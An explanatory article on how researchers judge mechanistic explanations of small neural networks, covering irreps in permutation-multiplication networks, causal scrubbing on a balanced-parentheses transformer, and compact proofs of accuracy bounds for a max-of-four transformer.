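# Evaluating the quality of mechanistic explanations of algorithms learned by small neural networks

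## What a small network learns and what an explanation of it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying the numbers inside it. A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of a network compute what, and how they combine to produce its outputs. Researchers have found it easier to produce explanations than to judge which of two is better. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that many papers rely on human intuition to judge an explanation. They cite two teams that studied the same small network on the same task and reached different conclusions about which algorithm it had learned.

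Much of the work on such questions uses small networks trained on exactly defined tasks. One such task is multiplying permutations, which means combining two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs, each with one right answer. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network on 40 per cent of these pairs (5,760) and tested it on all the others, so its behaviour on every possible input can be known.

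In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the same set-up and counted this access to the whole range of inputs among their advantages over people who interpret real-world models. It also helps that mathematicians understand the task thoroughly. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) contrasts this with a chatbot's refusals, where no single standard determines what the network should do. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) gives some reason to hope that the small cases resemble the large ones, noting that researchers have reported related internal features in large language models doing arithmetic. But these reports fall well short of showing that a method that works on a hundred neurons will work on billions of weights.

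### The network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They change with every input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

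The networks for multiplying permutations have one hidden layer. For inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, they compute

f(z | x, y) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU( lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) )

The sum runs over the neurons, numbered by i. Neuron i looks up one number for the left input, lᵢ(x), and one for the right input, rᵢ(y), and adds them. ReLU keeps the total if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The output weight uᵢ(z) sets how strongly the neuron counts for or against candidate z, and the bias b(z) is a constant added to z's score, whatever the input. That score, f(z | x, y), is called the logit of z, and the network outputs whichever of the 120 candidates has the highest logit.

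Chughtai and colleagues used 128 neurons, each described by three lists of 120 numbers. That makes 46,080 numbers, or 46,200 with the biases. An explanation has to replace them with something shorter. The ReLU causes most of the difficulty. Without it, every logit would be the sum of a number that depends only on x and a number that depends only on y, and no choice of such numbers can solve the task.

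Some small networks are transformers, the design used in current language models, and add a step called attention. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each position in its input sequence. At each position, an attention layer computes how much weight to give positions in the sequence and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them.

### Groups, cosets and irreps

Clock arithmetic is the simplest example of the algebra involved. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The twelve hours with this addition form a group, which is a set with a rule ⋆ that combines any two elements into an element of the set. In a group, (a ⋆ b) ⋆ c always equals a ⋆ (b ⋆ c), one element changes nothing (here 12), and every element has an inverse that undoes it (9 undoes 3). Networks trained on modular addition work with larger clocks, such as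 those with 59 or 113 hours.

Permutations also form a group, and by convention x ⋆ y means "first y, then x". The order matters. If we start from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. The same swaps in the opposite order give ACB and then CAB.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. On the clock, {12, 3, 6, 9} is a subgroup because adding any two of these hours gives one of the four. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. The clock's "multiplication" is addition, so adding 1 to each hour of the subgroup gives the coset {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5, 8, 11}. Together with the subgroup itself, these cosets cover the clock without overlap.

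The order in which permutations are multiplied matters. Take the subgroup with two elements, "do nothing" and "swap the first two places", and start from ABC. Swapping the last two places after each of these gives ACB and BCA, both with C in the middle. Swapping the last two places before each of them gives ACB and CAB, which both end in B. Left cosets of this subgroup therefore group permutations by where C goes, and right cosets group them by which letter ends up last. Similarly, the 24 permutations of five objects that leave the last object in place form a subgroup with five left cosets of 24 permutations each.

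An irreducible representation, or irrep, is a way of writing group elements as matrices that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks. The matrix for x times the matrix for y must equal the matrix for x ⋆ y. On the 12-hour clock, hour h can stand for a rotation of the plane by 30h degrees, whose matrix has the rows (cos 30h°, −sin 30h°) and (sin 30h°, cos 30h°). Multiplying the matrices for 10 and 3 combines rotations of 300 and 90 degrees. A rotation of 390 degrees is the same as one of 30 degrees, so the product is the matrix for 1. The 2 × 2 matrices do not split because no line through the centre keeps its direction under all twelve rotations. Rotations by 60h, 90h, 120h or 150h degrees give further irreps, each with its own frequency.

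For permutations of three objects the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. These do split, since every shuffle leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) as it was. Setting that direction aside leaves 2 × 2 matrices, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle whose corners stand for the three places:

| ABC becomes | Operation | Sign | Rows of the 2 × 2 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | nothing | +1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
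| CAB | all move right, the last to the front | +1 | (−1/2, −√3/2), (√3/2, −1/2) |
| BCA | all move left, the first to the back | +1 | (−1/2, √3/2), (−√3/2, −1/2) |
| ACB | swap the last two | −1 | (1, 0), (0, −1) |
| BAC | swap the first two | −1 | (−1/2, √3/2), (√3/2, 1/2) |
| CBA | swap the outer two | −1 | (−1/2, −√3/2), (−√3/2, 1/2) |

The sign column is itself an irrep. Its 1 × 1 matrices are +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. Another irrep sends every permutation to 1. That completes the list, because the squares of the irreps' sizes must add up to the number of elements, and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For five objects, the sizes are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and their squares add up to 120.

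Chughtai and colleagues found that the lists l, r and u in their trained networks consist almost entirely of combinations of entries from the matrices of a few irreps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They showed that an idealised form of training on the full multiplication table drives each neuron to a single irrep in a network that uses squaring instead of ReLU as its activation function.

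### Three kinds of claim

A researcher who explains such a network can claim to know which parts matter, what each part computes, and how the parts combine. The sign of a permutation is a case small enough to show all three. Wu and colleagues describe a pair of neurons that uses this sign. One computes ReLU(sgn(x) − sgn(y)) and the other ReLU(sgn(y) − sgn(x)), so both give 0 when x and y have the same sign, and one of them gives 2 when the signs differ. Up to scale, both neurons have the output weight −sgn(z), and the bias adds sgn(z). The logit is then sgn(z) when the signs agree and sgn(z) − 2·sgn(z) = −sgn(z) when they differ. In both cases the logit equals sgn(x)·sgn(y)·sgn(z), which is +1 for the 60 candidates with the correct sign and −1 for the other 60.

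Someone might report only that these two neurons matter for the sign. A fuller report would add that one neuron fires when x is even and y is odd, and the other when x is odd and y is even. Explaining why the correct candidates score higher than the others would still require looking at the output weights and the bias.

The bias is also not essential. Chughtai and colleagues found a version without it, in which four neurons, one for each combination of signs, serve the same purpose. Both versions favour the same candidates, so a network's answers alone are not enough to tell which one it uses.

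Modular addition is a larger and better-known case. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant. Both kinds usually place the numbers around a circle. In the clock procedure, the network adds the angles of the inputs a and b, and the logit of a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between successive numbers. In the pizza procedure, the network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and the logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). Both formulas are highest at the correct sum. The extra factor affects only the size of the logits, which shrink when a and b lie nearly opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared both formulas with the networks' actual logits. In a constant-attention network,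 with one circle isolated at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether these are really two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed all the neurons of one frequency together, including in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. The first-layer neurons of the supposed clock network traced out the same disc as those of the pizza network, and the team concluded that both designs implement one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the two as different at a low level but as instances of a single abstract procedure. The disagreement is partly about how coarse a description can be and still count as the algorithm,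 and neither side could have argued its case from the networks' answers alone.

### Judging an explanation

Three standards recur in this work. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Completeness is how much of the network's behaviour the explanation accounts for without leaving any important part as a black box. Simplicity is how much shorter and easier to grasp the explanation is than the network. Philosophers of science list more standards, but even these three conflict with one another.

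The account of the two sign neurons is faithful and simple, but it only narrows 120 candidates to 60. Printing all 46,200 numbers would be perfectly faithful and complete, yet would explain nothing. The clock formula is short and gives the right answer to every sum, but it gets the logits wrong for the constant-attention network.

Researchers who study language models usually apply these words to a circuit, a subset of a network's parts said to carry out a given computation. They call a circuit faithful if it performs nearly as well alone as the whole model does. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that a circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc. It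 separately scores how well a circuit does the task and how closely it tracks the full model.

The usual way to test a claim about parts is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what changes. For example, an experimenter can set an activation to zero or replace it with its average value. If the explanation is right, removing the parts it names should greatly reduce performance, while removing everything else should have little effect.

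Chughtai and colleagues tested their explanation by deleting components of the hidden activations and by replacing activations with the values it predicts. Their network started with a near-perfect loss of 0.00000238. Deleting the component that encodes the product x ⋆ y in one of the 4 × 4 irreps raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than the score of about 4.8 from guessing at random among 120 answers. Deleting the matching component for the sign irrep raised the loss only to 0.0009, which still leaves the right answer with a typical probability of about 99.9 per cent. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with the exact matrix entries that their explanation predicts, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

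Stander and colleagues claim that a neuron's inputs take nearly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup. To test this, they deleted the neurons that did not fit the pattern. Accuracy did not change in 126 of their 128 networks, and in the other two it fell to 99 and 98 per cent.

Each team's results seem to confirm its explanation, but the two explanations contradict each other. Wu and colleagues add that such interventions do not measure simplicity. This is one reason to turn an explanation into an accuracy bound, a proven minimum for the share of inputs a network gets right. Ablation works best for identifying which parts matter. If two accounts name the same part but disagree about what it computes, deleting that part will do the same damage whichever account is right.

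## Balanced parentheses: testing an explanation by swapping activations

Replacing the activation of part of a network with its activation on a different input is a more demanding test than deleting that part. If a neuron only encodes whether a number is even, using its activation on 4 when the input is 10 should not hurt the network's performance. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned this idea into a general procedure that makes all such swaps at once and produces a single score. The team tried it on a small transformer that labels strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.

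### The network and the proposed algorithm

A string of parentheses is balanced if every opening parenthesis has a later closing one to match it and nothing is left over. This is true exactly when the string passes two tests. First, it must contain equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Second, counting from right to left, the number of opening parentheses must never exceed the number of closing ones. The string `)(` passes the first test but fails the second, because no closing parenthesis follows its opening one.

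The network has three layers, each with two attention heads that work in parallel. It receives up to 40 parentheses after a start marker, and its answer comes from the activations at that marker. The team trained it on 100,000 strings, some of them deliberately tricky, but set out to explain only its behaviour on randomly generated strings. On those strings, about 26 per cent of which are balanced, the network is 99.99 per cent accurate, with a loss of 0.0003.

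Earlier inspection of the weights had suggested an algorithm. Head 0.0, the first head of the first layer, spreads its attention roughly evenly from the current position to the end of the string. Each opening parenthesis there contributes a vector in one direction, and each closing one a vector in almost exactly the opposite direction. If we call these vectors u and −u, and write p for the share of opening parentheses in that stretch, the head's output is

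p·u − (1 − p)·u = (2p − 1)·u

The output is zero when the two symbols are equally common, and otherwise its sign shows which is more common. Both tests can use p. The string is balanced if p is exactly 1/2 at the first position and at most 1/2 at every other. For `())(` the four values are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the string is unbalanced because the last value exceeds 1/2.

In the team's account, ordinary neurons in the first two layers then turn these values into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test to the start marker. Head 2.1 checks that no position has failed the nesting-depth test.

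### Swapping activations

To test an account like this, a researcher first draws it as a graph, with a box for each intermediate result and arrows for what depends on what. The simplest version for the checker has one box for equal counts, one for depth, and a third that gives "balanced" when both tests pass. The researcher also draws the network as a graph and matches each box to a part of it. The procedure then runs as follows:

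1. Pick a string at random as the reference and note its correct label.
2. For each part that the explanation covers, pick another string with the same result in the matching box, and use the part's activation on that string.
3. For the parts that the explanation leaves out, use activations from a string picked without restriction.
4. Where the explanation also covers how a part gets its own inputs, repeat steps 2 and 3 one stage further back.
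5. Let the network finish its computation from these mixed activations, and compute the loss against the reference's label.

Suppose the reference is `(())`. Head 2.0 may take its activation from `)()(`, which also has equal counts, and head 2.1 from `))`, which passes the depth test although it has too many closing parentheses. Neither string is balanced. If the explanation is right, the network should still output "balanced", because each head gives the same result as it would on the reference.

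Redwood's team preferred swapping activations over setting them to zero or to their average, because those values may be unlike any the network normally produces. A swapped-in activation is always one the network actually produces, but it carries no information about the reference input beyond what the explanation allows.

The team averaged the loss over 2,000 runs and placed it on a scale:

share of loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network)

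Here L_network is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss after shuffling its outputs among the strings. For the checker, L_network is 0.0003 and L_random is 4.30. With the simplest version of the explanation, L_scrubbed was 0.52, so the fraction recovered was (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88 per cent.

### More detail, lower scores

The team then refined the explanation in stages:

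| Version of the explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads 1.0 and 2.0 test for equal counts, head 2.1 tests depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also test that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: as B, and these two heads rely on the p that head 0.0 computes at the first position | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| D: as B, and head 2.1 combines a separate depth test from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
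| E: as D, with p corrected for the unevenness of head 0.0's attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F: C and E together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The step from A to B corrected a mistake. Head 2.0 reacts when a string starts with a closing parenthesis, so the swap with )()( in the example above harms the network's performance. Ruling out such swaps halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. But the team admitted that nobody could have known from the 88 per cent alone that something was missing. Scores near the top of the scale also differ little. When the team gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 a random output from head 0.0, instead of one that agreed on the test, the network still recovered 84 per cent. On that route, a fairly good account of head 0.0 scores only four points higher than no account at all.

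Versions C to F contain more of the mechanism than B but score lower, because each added claim permits more swaps, and those swaps expose any small errors in the claim. Version A combines activations from four strings, whereas F combines them from up to 51. Head 2.1 is affected most, since a single failed position is enough to make it signal "unbalanced". If each swapped-in position had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly registering as failed, a string of 40 positions would contain at least one such error about 55 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

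At the other extreme, someone could match the whole network to a single box labelled "is the string balanced?". The only permitted swaps would then be between strings with the same label, and the score would be 100 per cent, although nobody would have learned anything about the mechanism. The score therefore measures faithfulness at a given level of detail. It can rank A against B, which describe the same heads at the same level, but it cannot show that B is a better explanation than F.

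The 72 per cent score also doesn't mean that the team had explained 72 per cent of the network. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 per cent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, or about 87 per cent on this scale, which is much better than F. One of the team pointed this out after publication. The defence was that the scrubbed network makes its errors with extreme confidence, and that recalibrating its probabilities should bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. F's accuracy is 82 per cent, which does beat the 74 per cent from always answering "unbalanced".

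### False explanations that pass

Extra detail can also raise the score for a bad reason. In a variant of version D, the team split the signal at each position into pieces and drew the pieces from different strings. This should have made the test harder, yet the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. The team concluded that the gain was not legitimate. Mixing the pieces had diluted the false alarms. The sum of two identical random terms, each with variance σ², has variance 4σ², but the sum of two independent ones has variance only 2σ². When such variation hurts performance, an explanation that overlooks a correlation makes the network look better than it is.

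They also built a game in which a plainly false explanation scores far higher than the true one. A network has to guess one bit of a scrambled code that it cannot compute. In easy rounds a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1, in hard rounds a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20, and "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which averages 0.25. The false explanation is that the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Under this explanation, scrubbing replaces half of the network's refusals in hard rounds with outputs from easy rounds in which it happened to guess the required bit, and this raises the average to about 2.6.

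Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such cases in hand-built graphs whose workings they knew. Causal scrubbing did well on a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 orders as explanations, and the loss grew with the number of steps an explanation got wrong. Causal scrubbing failed on a graph that adds a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. They tested the false explanation that the last number is irrelevant. Swapping in the last number from another list leaves the error at 2 half the time, removes it a quarter of the time, and doubles it to 4 the other quarter. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

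This cancellation can happen only in a network that makes mistakes, because a perfect network can't improve on some inputs to offset damage on others. Scheurer and colleagues recommended checking the loss on individual inputs, where the errors of 0 and 4 would be obvious. They also warned about vague boxes. For example, an explanation with one box for "sorts the list" passes the test no matter which sorting method the network uses.

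One of Redwood's authors answered the second point by saying that a researcher who cares about the sorting method can divide the box into its steps, and the test will then reject the wrong method. The same author addressed cancellation by suggesting that researchers treat the score as a prediction that follows from the explanation. A false explanation can lead to a true prediction, so passing the test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it. The drawback of comparing outputs input by input is that an explanation would have to account for random noise in the network that has no effect on its average performance.

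Redwood's team preferred to fix this by letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever that changes the score most. In the simplest version, the adversary picks the most damaging of the permitted swaps, much as worst-case ablation does in proofs of accuracy bounds. Scheurer's group agreed that this would catch their main examples. But an adversary may need to redraw the network's graph in a way that does not fit the original explanation, and Redwood's team did not know how to combine the redrawn graph with that explanation.

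### Strings outside the test set

Causal scrubbing draws its swaps from a fixed collection of inputs, so its score applies only to inputs of that kind. The 93 per cent score does not measure how well version B explains the checker's behaviour on the tricky strings, where the checker performed poorly.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how badly an explanation can fail on inputs unlike those it was based on. They trained two-layer transformers to supply closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To do this, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position, and attends most where the two align best. The team simplified the trained networks by keeping only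 the few directions in which these vectors vary most, a common first step in interpretation.

With four directions, the simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On arrangements absent from training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The strongest directions seem to encode coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, while the distinctions needed for unfamiliar strings lie in weaker ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same effect in a simpler network. With two directions kept, that network still recognised an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one.

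A simplification can also perform better than the network it is meant to explain. When Friedman and colleagues forced all attention onto the single best-matching position, the network behaved like the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Predictions based on the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how often the original fails on deeper nesting.

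They found similar gaps in four-layer networks trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The largest gap came from simplifying a single head that helps to repeat names from earlier in the program. On such names, the simplified network agreed with the original 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java, so an explanation does not always fail on new kinds of input. The team thought that fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might close some of the gaps.

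### Many attention patterns for one task

Redwood's account of the checker began with a reading of its attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that such patterns reveal little on their own. They studied two-layer transformers on bracket strings of limited depth, and assumed for the proof that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Being right on strings of any length then essentially requires that the contributions of a matched pair cancel in the second layer. The correct next bracket stays the same however many matched pairs are inserted into a string, but if each pair leaves even a small remainder, the remainders eventually outweigh the one open bracket that matters. Head 0.0 in the checker relies on a similar cancellation between u and −u.

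Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every position equal weight and so carries no information about the brackets. Networks with attention fixed to this uniform pattern reached over 99 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training also produced widely varying attention patterns. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on the same string was about 2.2, against 2.85 for patterns generated at random. With a fixed first layer of the kind assumed in the proof, the difference fell to 0.24 for one choice of bracket encoding.

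Wen and colleagues object to inferring a network's algorithm from a single component, but they do not conclude that explaining a particular network is impossible. Their objection favours tests like causal scrubbing, which check all the claims about a network together. It also means that Redwood's explanation applies to one trained network and may not fit another that is equally accurate.

*Failure by Interference* (2025) examined large language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, that still make mistakes with balanced parentheses. Many attention heads and neurons in these models promote answers independently, and errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. An explanation that left out the unreliable parts could make a model look better than it is. Redwood's team had noted the same danger for parts that work against a useful rule.

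### How researchers came to regard the method

Redwood's own conclusions were mostly negative. Besides the checker, the team tested a popular account of induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by copying what followed it the first time. The simple account recovered 35 per cent of the loss in a two-layer language model and needed several amendments to reach 86 per cent. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he wrote that such results had led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He added that few others had adopted the method, which takes effort to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the method had been useful on small networks, where the accepted explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

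The underlying idea of matching a network to a simpler graph has lasted better. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network, and proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

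## The largest of four numbers: turning an explanation into a proof

Causal scrubbing scores an explanation by its average result, which lets some false explanations pass. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) considers the worst case instead. It uses explanations of small transformers to prove how often the transformers are right. The transformers pick the largest of four numbers, a task small enough for the researchers to compare every proof with the exact accuracy.

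### How the network finds the largest number

Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The transformer has one attention head and no ReLU neurons, and it gives its answer at the last position. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences. That is less than 2.5 per cent of the total, yet the networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 0.9992.

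Apart from small terms that depend on position, the logit of a candidate z for the sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

logit(z) = a₁·C(t₁, z) + a₂·C(t₂, z) + a₃·C(t₃, z) + a₄·C(t₄, z) + D(t₄, z)

Here aᵢ is the share of attention on the i-th number, and the four shares add up to 1. The copying table C records how strongly attention to a number favours each candidate. The direct table D records what the final number contributes without passing through the attention head. Each aᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power S(t₄, tᵢ), where S is a table of attention scores. Multiplying the network's weight matrices gives all three 64-by-64 tables.

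The team found a simple algorithm in these tables. The network attends far more to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. The score S rises by about 1.24 each time tᵢ increases by one, almost regardless of the final number, so each number receives e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 17, 20, 12, 19, the 20 gets 76 per cent of the attention, the 19 gets 22 per cent, and the other two share the rest. In table C, the entry that favours the attended number itself exceeds the other entries by about 22 on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01 per cent of sequences contain nothing larger.

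Position and the direct table have almost no effect. When the team removed the influence of position on attention, average accuracy was 0.9993.

The table S is also very close to rank one, which means that multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row almost reproduces it. Any table is a sum of rank-one pieces, and singular value decomposition finds these pieces and their sizes. The largest piece of S was about 620 times the size of the next. The largest piece's column is nearly constant and its row rises steadily, as expected if the model attends more to larger numbers, whatever the final number is.

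### What counts as a compact proof

A proof of an accuracy bound consists of a program, the verifier, that calculates a number b from the network's weights, and an argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation helps researchers design the verifier. A false explanation can make b low, but b is still a valid lower bound.

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs, because the general argument is short by comparison. They measure tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy. A proof is compact if verifying it takes fewer operations than running the network on every input. Most earlier work on verifying neural networks had proved only that small changes to a particular input leave the answer unchanged.

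Some proofs require no understanding of the network. Zero is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy and takes no computation. Brute force gives the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counting the right answers. Stopping partway and counting the remaining sequences as wrong also gives a valid bound, so a tenth of the operations would prove about a tenth of the accuracy. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on the project, uses this linear relationship between operations and proven accuracy as the baseline that an explanation has to beat.

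The proofs have one formal gap. The general argument treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The team left accounting for this rounding to future work.

### A proof as a worst-case ablation

A proof works like an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of a network with whichever values would do the most harm. The team calls this pessimal ablation.

Suppose that, for some group of inputs, copying gives the right answer a lead of at least 20 over every rival, and that the direct table never shifts the difference between two logits by more than 5. Then the right answer leads by at least 15 on every input in the group, and the verifier doesn't have to work out what the direct table does on each one. But if the shift could reach 25, the verifier would have to count the whole group as wrong, even if the network gets all of it right. A low bound can therefore mean either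 that the network makes mistakes or that the explanation allows for worse effects than actually occur. For networks that are 99.92 per cent accurate, almost all of the shortfall comes from the second cause.

Using the worst case also prevents the cancellation that undermined causal scrubbing, in which improvements on some inputs offset damage on others. Unlike causal scrubbing, the proof covers every possible sequence rather than a sample. Because the verifier bounds each group of sequences separately, a researcher can reweight the groups to get a bound for a setting where some sequences are more common than others.

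### The cubic proof

Brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵, because the verifier checks only "pure sequences", which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. The name "cubic" refers to the roughly 64³ ways of choosing three numbers.

Take the sequence 5, 12, 30, 8. If the network outputs 30 for both 5, 5, 30, 8 and 12, 12, 30, 8, it must also output 30 for the original sequence, because attention produces a weighted average. Any wrong candidate's lead over 30 is a fraction whose numerator is the sum of each number's effect times its weight and whose denominator is the sum of the weights. If this fraction is p/q and r/s for the two sequences with a repeated number, it is (p + r)/(q + s) for the original, which lies between the other two, as 3/7 lies between 1/4 and 2/3. So if the wrong candidate's lead is negative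 for both of those sequences, it is also negative for the original.

The verifier can then count many sequences at once. Suppose that the final number is 8 and that the largest number, 30, appears once among the first three positions. The 30 can go in any of 3 positions, and each of the other two can hold any of 30 smaller numbers, which makes 3 × 30² = 2,700 sequences. If the pure sequences come out right for 28 of the 30 smaller numbers, the verifier can count 3 × 28² = 2,352 sequences as right after checking only 30 cases.

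This argument keeps each attention share tied to the number that receives it. A cruder proof that allowed any attention shares would have to include the case where the largest number receives no attention, so its bound would be zero. The cubic verifier does allow separately for the worst effect of position, which may not coincide with the worst case for the numbers themselves. Such allowances lower the average bound to 0.9531.

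The proof uses little of the explanation. It relies on the split into separate tables and on the small role of position, but not on attention rising with the size of a number. Even so, it takes far less computation than brute force on longer sequences. On further networks that pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, the average bounds were 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent, and the verifier took less than two minutes. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the 2020 language model GPT-3.

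### The sub-cubic proofs

A still shorter proof can't go through every combination of three numbers, so the verifier has to use the algorithm itself. Attention falls by a factor of 3.4 with each step down from the largest number, so numbers well below it hardly matter, whatever their values.

In one network the team measured, attending to the largest number usually gave the right answer a lead of at least 7, while attending to a smaller number could typically favour a wrong answer by up to 43. A number one step below the largest gets 3.4 times less attention, so it could favour a wrong answer by about 43/3.4 ≈ 13, which is more than the lead. This effect shrinks quickly as the gap grows, to at most 43/3.4³ ≈ 1.1 at three steps below the largest and about 0.3 at four.

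The sub-cubic verifier therefore treats all numbers at least a certain gap below the largest as one group. It assumes the most attention that any member could receive and the most that attention to any member could harm the prediction, even if these two maximums come from different numbers. It counts a sequence as wrong if a smaller number falls inside the gap. The gaps were usually between 1 and 5, and they excluded about 7 per cent of sequences.

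Finding the gaps took longer than a brute-force proof would have, at least with the team's simple search. This doesn't lengthen the proof, because the verifier receives the gaps and just has to check that they work. Proof length therefore measures only the computation needed to check an explanation.

The result is a proof with about 2²¹ operations and an average bound of 0.702.

### The mean+diff trick

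Half of that bound depends on a piece of bookkeeping that the team calls the mean+diff trick. Without it, the average bound is 0.349. The trick applies when the verifier needs the minimum of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only afford to go through two variables at a time. Suppose that the sum is the lead of the right answer, and that x, y and z can each be 1 or 2:

| | f when x = 1 | f when x = 2 | Average of f | g when z = 1 | g when z = 2 |
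|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| y = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The true minimum is 0 + 9 = 9. The obvious method adds the smallest f to the smallest g and gets 0 + 1 = 1. This bound is valid but poor, because f = 0 requires y = 2 and g = 1 requires y = 1.

With the trick, the verifier first replaces f by its average for each y. The smallest sum of this average and g is 1 + 9 = 10, where both numbers come from the same row. The verifier then subtracts the largest amount by which f falls below its average, which is 12 − 10 = 2, to get a bound of 8. This bound proves that the right answer would stay ahead even if some other part of the network could reduce the lead by up to 5. The obvious method could not have proved this.

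The trick works well when f varies little with x, but it can make the bound worse when f varies a lot. In these networks, the final number serves as x because the attention scores barely depend on it. Using this fact about the mechanism raises the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 and barely lengthens the proof.

### Shorter proofs and tighter bounds

The team tried 102 strategies in all: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 versions of the sub-cubic one. The versions differ mainly in how they save work on the score table S and the direct table D. A low-rank version, for example, calculates the largest pieces of a table exactly and only limits the size of the rest. The following table gives averages over the 151 networks:

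| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank S | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank S and D | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest treatment of S | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Cheapest treatment of S and D | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

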